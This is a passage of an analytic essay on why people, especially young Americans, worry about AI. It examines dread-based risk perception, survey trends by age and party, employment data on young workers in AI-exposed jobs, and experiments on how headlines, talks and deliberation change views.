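Not everyone links risk and benefit this way, either. In 1978, the League's members showed little systematic relationship between their judgments of risk and benefit across the 30 hazards. A later study, described by Slovic and colleagues, sorted people by how they judged risks and benefits. "Polarized" people thought that more beneficial activities were less risky, but another group considered some activities both risky and highly beneficial. Many young people abroad may be like the second group, since adults under 35 in the Ipsos survey of 32 countries were both the most nervous and the most excited about AI.

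Young Americans look more like people who have soured on AI in general, because the share who were mainly excited fell as their concern rose. But Pew's question measures concern relative to excitement, so greater concern alone could have lowered that share.

### Explaining hazards is different from explaining people

Most of the evidence for the psychometric paradigm is about why people in general find one hazard riskier than another. Explaining who worries about AI is a different problem, because it requires knowing why some people worry more than others about the same hazard.

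Slovic and colleagues tested their theory on both questions, using ratings by 95 people. They first correlated the average ratings across 30 hazards. Then, for each hazard separately, they checked whether people who rated it higher on a quality also thought it was riskier. The table shows how strongly some qualities correlated with perceived risk.

| Quality | Across 30 hazards | Across people, average for all hazards | Across people, nuclear power | Across people, bicycles |
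| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal consequences | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

Dread explains about 46% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, but only about 4% of the variation between people, where the correlation is 0.19 (squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains). Even for nuclear power, the classic example of a dreaded technology, dread explains only about 6% of the variation between people. How controllable a hazard seemed had almost no relationship with perceived risk in either comparison, which is surprising because people often mention control when they explain their fears.

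Averaging is one reason for the contrast. Suppose that each rating combines a view that everyone shares with a personal quirk, that the shared views of dread and risk have a correlation of ρ across hazards, and that the quirks are unrelated to anything. If the quirks vary σ² times as much as the shared views, the correlation between the average ratings of *n* people is

$$r_n = \frac{\rho}{1+\sigma^2/n}$$

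With ρ = 0.7 and σ² = 4, the correlation between dread and perceived risk across hazards is 0.14 for one person's ratings. Averaging 95 people's ratings raises it to 0.67 because their quirks mostly cancel out. But if we compared those 95 people's ratings of a single hazard, they would differ only in their quirks, so the correlation would be zero and dread would not predict which of them saw the most risk.

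Researchers in Santiago, Chile, separated the effect of averaging from the effect of comparing people. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) reports that the usual dimensions explain less when researchers analyse individual ratings instead of averages, and also when they compare people instead of hazards. The two reductions were about the same size. Noisy data therefore explains only part of the weak results for individuals.

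Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, pointed out that most studies had averaged their data and could have missed differences in how individuals see hazards. They analyzed a Swiss survey of 26 hazards using a method that keeps each person's ratings separate, and recommended that other researchers do the same. Sjöberg goes further in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, arguing that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained and that dread has little explanatory power. In his view, the many successful replications prove little because nearly all used the same misleading method.

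Slovic and colleagues expected the correlations between people to be low, for several reasons. Careless answers obscure real relationships, and some people avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. Correlations are also hard to detect when everyone gives similar answers. If all the participants dread nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some think it riskier than others do, even if it is the reason they all consider it risky. Slovic and colleagues cite a study that deliberately recruited people with very different opinions, from environmental campaigners to nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships found by comparing hazards also appeared when comparing its 367 respondents.

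*Participant-focused analysis* also defends the classic model. It reports that two factors, catastrophic potential and personal effect, give interpretable information about individuals, and concludes that the model may be able to explain differences between people as well as between hazards.

These replies show that the 4% figure is probably too low, but not by how much. People's opinions about AI differ enough for a study to detect, so a good study of AI would be a fairer test than one of bicycles. Until someone does that study, the psychometric paradigm is good evidence about why AI might worry people more than power mowers do, but only weak evidence about why a 25-year-old might worry more than a 55-year-old.

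### Is dread a cause of worry or another name for it?

Even a strong correlation between dread and worry might not explain why people worry about AI, because the two are nearly the same feeling. One question in the Basel Risk Norms asks whether a risk is one that people "can reason about calmly" or have "great dread for". Someone who is very worried about AI will probably choose dread.

The problem is smaller for qualities that describe the hazard, such as whether it would kill people or whether anyone can control it. Someone could believe a hazard would kill people without being at all worried. In Slovic and colleagues' data, fatal consequences predicted perceived risk slightly better than dread did, both across hazards and across people, so the explanation doesn't depend entirely on a question about feelings.

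Still, feelings can influence answers about facts. Someone who is anxious about losing work to AI, for example, may therefore come to see it as deadlier and less controllable, as the affect heuristic predicts. Kieslich and colleagues assume the opposite order, in which people first judge how threatening an AI system is and then feel afraid if they see no way to cope. A survey that asks all the questions at once can't show which came first.

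The questions researchers ask also affect which concerns people report. Slovic and colleagues mention a survey that let people describe industrial hazards in their own words. Nobody mentioned the danger to future generations, although people had seemed concerned about it when asked to rate it. Asking people how catastrophic AI is may likewise make them consider something that isn't normally part of their worry.

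### Does dread of AI differ by age?

None of these studies measured dread of AI well enough to compare age groups. Hussain and colleagues averaged the ratings of younger and older people together. Brauner and colleagues compared ages, but they asked about perceived risk rather than dread.

In the German survey, older people saw more risk in AI and less benefit. The correlation between age and perceived risk was 0.20, so age explained about 4% of the differences in perceived risk. Pew also found that older Germans were more concerned than younger ones in 2025, but recent American forecasts of harm to society show the opposite pattern.

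People who felt more prepared for AI saw slightly less risk in it. Brauner and colleagues describe this as a reason to improve AI literacy, but they didn't test what people knew. Their scale, adapted from one for medical students, uses people's own ratings of how well they understand and can use AI. Accounting for readiness for AI and for technology in general reduced the link between age and perceived risk by about a fifth. Age, gender and both kinds of readiness together explained only 6% of the differences in perceived risk.

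Brauner and colleagues suggest that experts see less risk than the public because they are more familiar with AI, but their younger age may also account for some of the gap. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Judging from the reported statistics, the 15-point gap in perceived risk is about half a standard deviation. If age matters as much among experts as among the public, the 14.5-year difference would account for about a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly two-fifths of the gap.

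Could growing dread explain why young Americans have become more worried? In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. If the strength of people's concern follows a bell curve, this means that the whole curve moved up by about 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose that dread causes concern, and that the link between them is as strong as the link between dread and perceived risk for nuclear power. The necessary increase in dread, in standard deviations, would be

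$$\frac{0.4}{0.24} \approx 1.7$$

The typical young adult in 2026 would then have to dread AI more than about 95% of young adults did two years earlier, which is hard to believe. The true correlation could be 0.5 if careless answers weakened the measured one. Dread would then have to increase by 0.8 standard deviations, which is still a very large change in two years. The calculation uses a figure from 95 people who rated a different technology decades ago, so it only shows that a modest increase in dread probably wouldn't be enough.

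The dread explanation also has to account for people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell over the same period. If dread is the cause, AI must have come to seem more catastrophic or uncontrollable to people in their twenties and less so to people in their fifties. Surveys could check this by asking people of all ages every year how catastrophic and how uncontrollable AI seems, separately from how worried they are.

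## Are young people's fears about jobs well founded?

Job loss is the easiest AI risk for testing whether people's fears are based on evidence, because researchers can compare those fears with employment records. If young people's fears are based on evidence, they should match what has happened to young workers and be stronger among people whose work AI can do.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

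McClain and Park report that most Americans of every age expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and that young adults have become much more likely to expect this.

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 |

The 12-point rise among adults under 30 is about twice what chance would plausibly produce. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a similar rise among this age group in one year, from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. The share who expected AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

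Young adults aren't clearly the most pessimistic age group. In Gallup's survey, 79% of all adults and 84% of those aged 45 to 59 expected fewer jobs. Only the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 shows pessimism falling steadily with age, from 81% of Generation Z to 57% of the Silent Generation (84% and 63% excluding people with no opinion). This may be because Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", while Pew and Gallup asked about the number of jobs. A student sending out applications may be thinking mainly about openings.

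Expecting fewer jobs doesn't reliably make people more concerned about AI in general. Adults aged 30 to 49 are as likely as those under 30 to expect fewer jobs, but their general concern has risen much less since 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly while general concern fell. If jobs are behind young people's growing concern, it is probably because they have more to lose than adults aged 30 to 49 who also expect fewer jobs.

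### Judging the economy and judging one's own job

Far fewer people worry about their own jobs than expect AI to reduce opportunities in general. The table shows Quinnipiac's results as percentages. The last two columns cover only people with jobs.

| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities | Very or somewhat concerned AI may make their own job obsolete | Use AI at work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
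| Generation Z | 81 | 26 | 21 |
| Millennials | 71 | 34 | 37 |
| Generation X | 67 | 25 | 39 |
| Baby Boomers | 66 | 35 | 28 |

These answers are compatible. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would still have theirs. People also have different information about the two questions. They have to rely largely on the news to forecast what will happen across the country, whereas a payroll clerk can see for herself how much of her work a chatbot does well.

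Worry about one's own job is a better test of informed reasoning than forecasts for the whole country, and it seems to follow exposure to AI. Similar shares of white-collar and blue-collar workers (71% and 73%) expected fewer opportunities nationally, but 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were also much more likely to use AI at work (49% against 18%). The 10-point difference in concern is probably real, since its margin of error is about 8 points if the two groups were of similar size.

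The differences between generations in personal worry could easily be due to chance, because Quinnipiac interviewed only 800 people with jobs. Still, Generation Z is the most pessimistic about opportunities but no more worried than average about its own jobs. One reason may be that Quinnipiac asked only people with jobs about personal worry, which excluded graduates who can't find a first job. The question also covered only current jobs, so a barista who hopes to become an accountant might report feeling safe despite being very worried about accounting jobs.

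Most young people expect finding a job to be hard. The research firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for Axios' *Youth poll* in summer 2026, and 78% said finding a job would be somewhat or very difficult if they were looking today.

The same poll found that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This sounds like a large exaggeration next to a YouGov survey from the same week, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), in which only about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. But the two figures are compatible. If a share *q* of people have lost a job to AI, the chance that a circle of *n* people includes at least one of them is

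$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 3% of people have lost a job, a circle of ten has a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Most people know more than ten others, so 27% is not surprisingly high, although job losses probably cluster in some circles.

It is hard to know whether AI caused a particular layoff. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that some layoffs blamed on AI seem to have had other motives, such as freeing up money to invest in AI or undoing excessive hiring during the pandemic. People who lose their jobs often know only the reason their employer gives.

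### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could speed up or take over their tasks. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. This estimate allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in sales.

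Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It emphasises a simpler comparison. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The shortfall in the exposed occupations, compared with where employment would be if it had kept pace, is

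$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Job losses so far have been narrow. Across all ages, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the losses. These figures don't support the claim that AI has already reduced the total number of jobs, but they can't rule out losses over the next 10 or 20 years.

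Employers mostly cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. This matches the polls rather well, since young people expect few opportunities but aren't especially worried about the jobs they have.

Differences between occupations also suggest that AI is reducing young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with the chatbot Claude to distinguish occupations in which people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those in which it mostly assists them. A one-standard-deviation increase in having AI do tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4% lower for those aged 26 to 30, with little or no difference for older workers. Greater use of AI as an assistant was not associated with lower employment.

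The timing also suggests that young people's concern may be linked to falling employment. According to Fortune (2026), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 2.8% up to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that. General concern about AI among adults under 30 began to rise steeply after 2024.

Young people without degrees may be doing worse than graduates, though graduates get most of the attention. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as the technology improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most, and rose by 3% in the quarter where it grew least. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the number fell by about 15% in the first group and rose by 2% in the second.

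### Did AI cause the decline?

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply that March, which tends to discourage hiring. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations was rising before the launch.

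Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody and lays nobody off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because a quarter of its members turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues replace the people who age out of it. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

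Google sells AI, so its economists have an interest in this conclusion, but the objection is good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the part about interest rates by adjusting for how strongly each occupation usually responds to them. The table shows, in percentage points, how employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations changed relative to the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

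| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for interest rates | Adjusted for education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the result for the youngest workers. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

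Adjusting for education matters much more. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate for the youngest workers to 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Whether to make this adjustment is a matter of judgment. The smaller figure is better if something else has hurt graduates, such as the pandemic's effect on their schooling. But if AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

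The pandemic also complicates the comparison. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 came after November 2022, so a return to normal can't account for them.

The gap is also much smaller in national data, which is a bigger reason for doubt. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge that estimates that allow for firm-wide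 changes in hiring, as the 16% figure from 2025 did, have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They calculated the difference between the change in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI and the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. They found a relative decline of about 16% by the end of 2025 in government data on hiring and employment by industry. In a monthly household survey, the decline was about 12% up to September 2026, but only 2% when the data were combined differently.

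However, the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths produced relative declines of 15% to 18% in the same kinds of jobs, so young workers in these jobs evidently suffer in ordinary downturns too. But older workers in exposed industries also lost ground in those recessions, whereas this time their employment seems to have held steady or grown slightly.

Unemployment figures give less cause for alarm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with those of the previous four summers, and with older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* objects to relying on the unemployment rate, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. But Fairlie and Wu still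 found no significant rise when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one.

These results could all be true. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't counted as unemployed either. If this is common, many young people's fears about their chosen careers would be justified even though they could still find work.

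Evidence from other countries is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Danish study that found no discernible effect of AI on overall employment and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff. Workers' fears may reflect these differences. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that Danes were the least afraid of AI replacing them. But Denmark also gives generous support to people who lose their jobs, which could make workers less afraid regardless of how AI affects employment.

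### What experts expect for junior hiring

Specialists don't expect entry-level hiring at large technology companies to recover soon. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel to forecast what share of new hires at the top 15 companies would have a year's experience or less. That share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, but had since fallen to 7%. The median expert forecast for 2040 was 7.8%, and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) expected 10%.

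A general hiring slowdown wouldn't lower this share unless companies cut junior hiring more than the rest. The share was still at its 2019 level in 2023, a year after interest rates began to rise. Both facts suggest that companies have come to prefer experienced workers, though they don't show why. Some of the forecasters expected AI to keep junior hiring low, while others cited the wider economy.

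For a young person who wants to work at one of these companies, pessimism is therefore in line with expert opinion. But the forecast covers only 15 companies in one industry, and it predicts who will get hired rather than how many jobs there will be, so it gives little support to the belief that AI will reduce jobs across the country.

### Exposure, headlines or a weak job market?

Young people are right that it has become harder to start a career in many occupations exposed to AI. Their fears might be a response to AI's effects on particular jobs. But they might also come from news coverage, or from a poor job market that people blame on AI, in which case young people would be right only by luck.

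News coverage would help explain why people aged 45 to 59 have also become more pessimistic about jobs, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had grown by about 10% since 2022. People in their fifties may be thinking about their children's prospects, though. Among adults under 30, pessimism rose by 13 points in roughly the period when the shortfall in exposed jobs grew from 15% to 19%. That seems a large reaction to a fairly small change, unless many young people were only then learning about a decline that had begun earlier.

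The job market has also been weak for reasons unrelated to AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* reports that the slowdown was very strong in teenagers' summer jobs, even though AI is not replacing workers such as lifeguards. The institute's *September's Jobs Data Will Reveal How Worried We Should Be* (2026) reports that job growth weakened every month after March 2026, and links this to the Iran war. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Axios that with AI "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause". In the same poll, 71% of young adults said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, which suggests that AI itself is not the main source of their gloom.

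Comparing young people heading for different occupations could distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how worried each explanation predicts they will be that AI will take the jobs they want.

| Main source of the fear | Jobs AI can do, where hiring has fallen (such as customer service) | Jobs AI can't do, where hiring has fallen (such as summer work) | Jobs where AI mostly assists and hiring has held up |
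| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's real effect on the job | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| General news about AI and jobs | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A weak job market blamed on AI | Strong | Strong | Weak |

All three explanations predict that would-be customer service workers will be afraid, so their fear can't settle the question. The other two groups are more useful. If the news has focused on certain occupations, researchers would also need to measure the coverage of each one and look for occupations with many alarming headlines but steady hiring.

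The difference between white-collar and blue-collar workers in Quinnipiac's poll is a hint that AI's real effect on jobs accounts for some of the fear. But those categories are very broad, and the poll covered workers of all ages. A survey comparing two groups of young people would need about 200 people in each to measure the difference to within 10 percentage points, and more after weighting. It should also ask what job each person hopes to get, since young people's current jobs may have little to do with the careers they fear losing.

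## Does information change people's minds, or do politics and trust?

People's fears can match the evidence without being caused by it. A student might worry about a career in programming because she has read the hiring figures, because a politician she admires is worried, or because she distrusts the people who run AI companies. Experiments can separate these causes if researchers vary the quality of the evidence independently of its tone and source.

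Researchers could randomly give each person one of four reports about a safety test of an AI system. The table shows how each report should change people's worry, depending on what they respond to.

| Report | If people respond to evidence | If people respond to tone | If people follow sources they trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming, strong evidence, distrusted source | More worried | More worried | Little change |
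| Alarming, weak evidence, trusted source | Little change | More worried | More worried |
| Reassuring, strong evidence, distrusted source | Less worried | Less worried | Little change |
| Reassuring, weak evidence, trusted source | Little change | Less worried | Less worried |

Experiments on AI have mostly changed what people read or heard without changing how good the evidence was, so they provide only part of this test.

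### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run at the University of Zurich with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks from AI, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

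The study tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings, in points on the scale given.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
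| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because even if every prediction were wrong, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance. Only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remain clearly significant. The only sign of distraction, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, just misses significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third study.

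The effects are small. An increase of 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 6% of the range, and an increase of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 3%.

In the first study, headlines about catastrophe also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by about two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential harm. People hadn't read anything about immediate harm, so they may have formed a worse general impression of AI and rated every harm higher. A more reasonable explanation is that someone who learns AI might be powerful enough to escape human control could sensibly conclude that it is also powerful enough to take jobs.

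In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried about present risks". But participants rated the harm they expected from AI, not how worried they were. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, though, much as Germans in an earlier survey rated the destruction of humanity no riskier than automated lending.

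*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction complaint, but points out that extinction warnings could still divert funding and regulators' attention. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, written by advocates of AI governance, argues that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people and that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms such as lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's participants took nearer harms more seriously, but that doesn't mean messages about those harms are more persuasive, because people who already believe something have less room to be persuaded of it.

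### A talk about extinction

Hearing an hour of argument might change people's minds more than reading five headlines. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin raised objections in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience then asked questions.

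Attendees were asked before and after the event to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

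| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Chance is not a good explanation for the overall rise. Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. They compare the hypothesis that people who changed their answer had a 29 in 35 chance of raising it with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to go either way:

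$$\frac{(29/35)^{29}\,(6/35)^{6}}{(1/2)^{35}} \approx 3{,}734$$

This slightly overstates the case, because the researchers chose the 29 in 35 after seeing the results. More importantly, we can't tell from it why people's views changed. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to an advocate may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

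The larger changes among newcomers are what informed reasoning predicts. Suppose that a person has already seen an amount *n* of evidence, which supports an estimate *x*, and then sees an amount *m* of new evidence that supports an estimate *y*. If they weigh all of it equally, their estimate will change by

$$\frac{m}{n+m}\,(y-x)$$

Someone who has already seen as much evidence as the talk provides should move halfway to *y*, while someone who has seen nine times as much should move only a tenth of the way. But newcomers would also move further if not knowing the usual replies made them easier to persuade.

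Before the talk, newcomers and people who knew the arguments well gave similar estimates, but afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. If newcomers were just catching up on what the others knew, we would expect the two groups to give similar estimates after the talk too. Perhaps the newcomers had heard the case for danger without hearing all the replies to it. The difference favours the less flattering explanation, but only weakly, because there were just 15 newcomers and 10 self-described experts.

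Repeating the event with a speaker who thinks the risk is small would provide a useful comparison. If newcomers' views shifted just as far in the opposite direction, they would probably be responding to whoever was speaking. Researchers should also ask attendees' ages, which Kestin and Soares did not do. The audience included 13 retired people and only 4 undergraduates, so it provides very weak evidence about young people.

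### Hearing more than one side

Deliberative polling avoids some of these problems. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, the organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced reading material. Participants discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then take the survey again. Average opinion often changes a lot, and participants become measurably better informed about the subject. On complex policy questions, the method can also bring opposing political groups closer together.

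Deliberation doesn't necessarily make people more worried about AI. In one Deliberative Poll, participants became more supportive overall as they learned how governments could use AI to help resettle refugees, assign people to a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. This is more consistent with people reasoning from what they learn than with any discussion of AI alarming them, although they may respond differently to discussions of AI's most dangerous uses.

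More recent forums cover consumer protection and AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum on a Colorado law about automated decisions, with 202 participants from across the United States and a control group of 273. Stanford FSI reports that a month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The companies have an interest in the results, so outsiders have good reason to check whether the reading material was balanced.

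Forums of this size are too small to show much about age. A comparison of 202 participants with a control group of 273 has a margin of error of about 9 points. For adults under 30, who would make up about 40 of the participants and 55 of the control group, the margin is about 20 points. Following each person's change of opinion would reduce the error, but probably not enough to detect a modest difference between young and old. To detect one, researchers would have to recruit extra young people or combine several forums.

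### Taking a view from a party

Few people will attend a deliberative forum, and most will hear about AI from politicians and the media. The political scientist John Zaller argued that the public relies on these elites to form political opinions instead of working through the issues. AI is complex, and according to *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, cues from elites have more influence when an issue is complex, when people know little about it, and when the elites seem to share their beliefs.

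If Americans take their views on AI from their parties, Democrats and Republicans should move apart when party leaders do. Until recently, surveys showed little sign of this. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. More recent surveys show a clear divide.

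| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very concerned | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

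The YouGov figures come from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026), and the AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

The results differ from Pew's partly because the questions differ. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the gap between the parties halves when we count people who are somewhat concerned along with those who are very concerned, because the parties differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. Pew's question doesn't measure strength of worry, so it would tend to hide this difference.

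But political differences have also changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Pew's figures shifted in the same direction. Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2023, but that gap had disappeared by 2025.

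Opinion about government changed even more sharply. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how confident they were that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The obvious cause is the change from a Democratic to a Republican president.

This looks like party loyalty, but it could also be a reasonable response to a change of policy. President Trump has resisted slowing down AI development, so someone who wants strict rules has good reason to have lost confidence. A change of opinion about the technology itself would be a better sign of loyalty, since AI's ability to escape human control doesn't depend on who is president. YouGov's results on AI ending humanity come closer, but they measure worry, which may increase when people think the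 government is ignoring a danger.

The reputations of AI companies are also hard to interpret. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and is now 12 points higher. Anthropic's scores in the two parties differ by only 1 point, although it angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans simply followed the administration, we might expect them to rate Anthropic much lower than Democrats do. But most other AI companies have become more popular with Republicans relative to Democrats, and the dispute could be why Anthropic has not.

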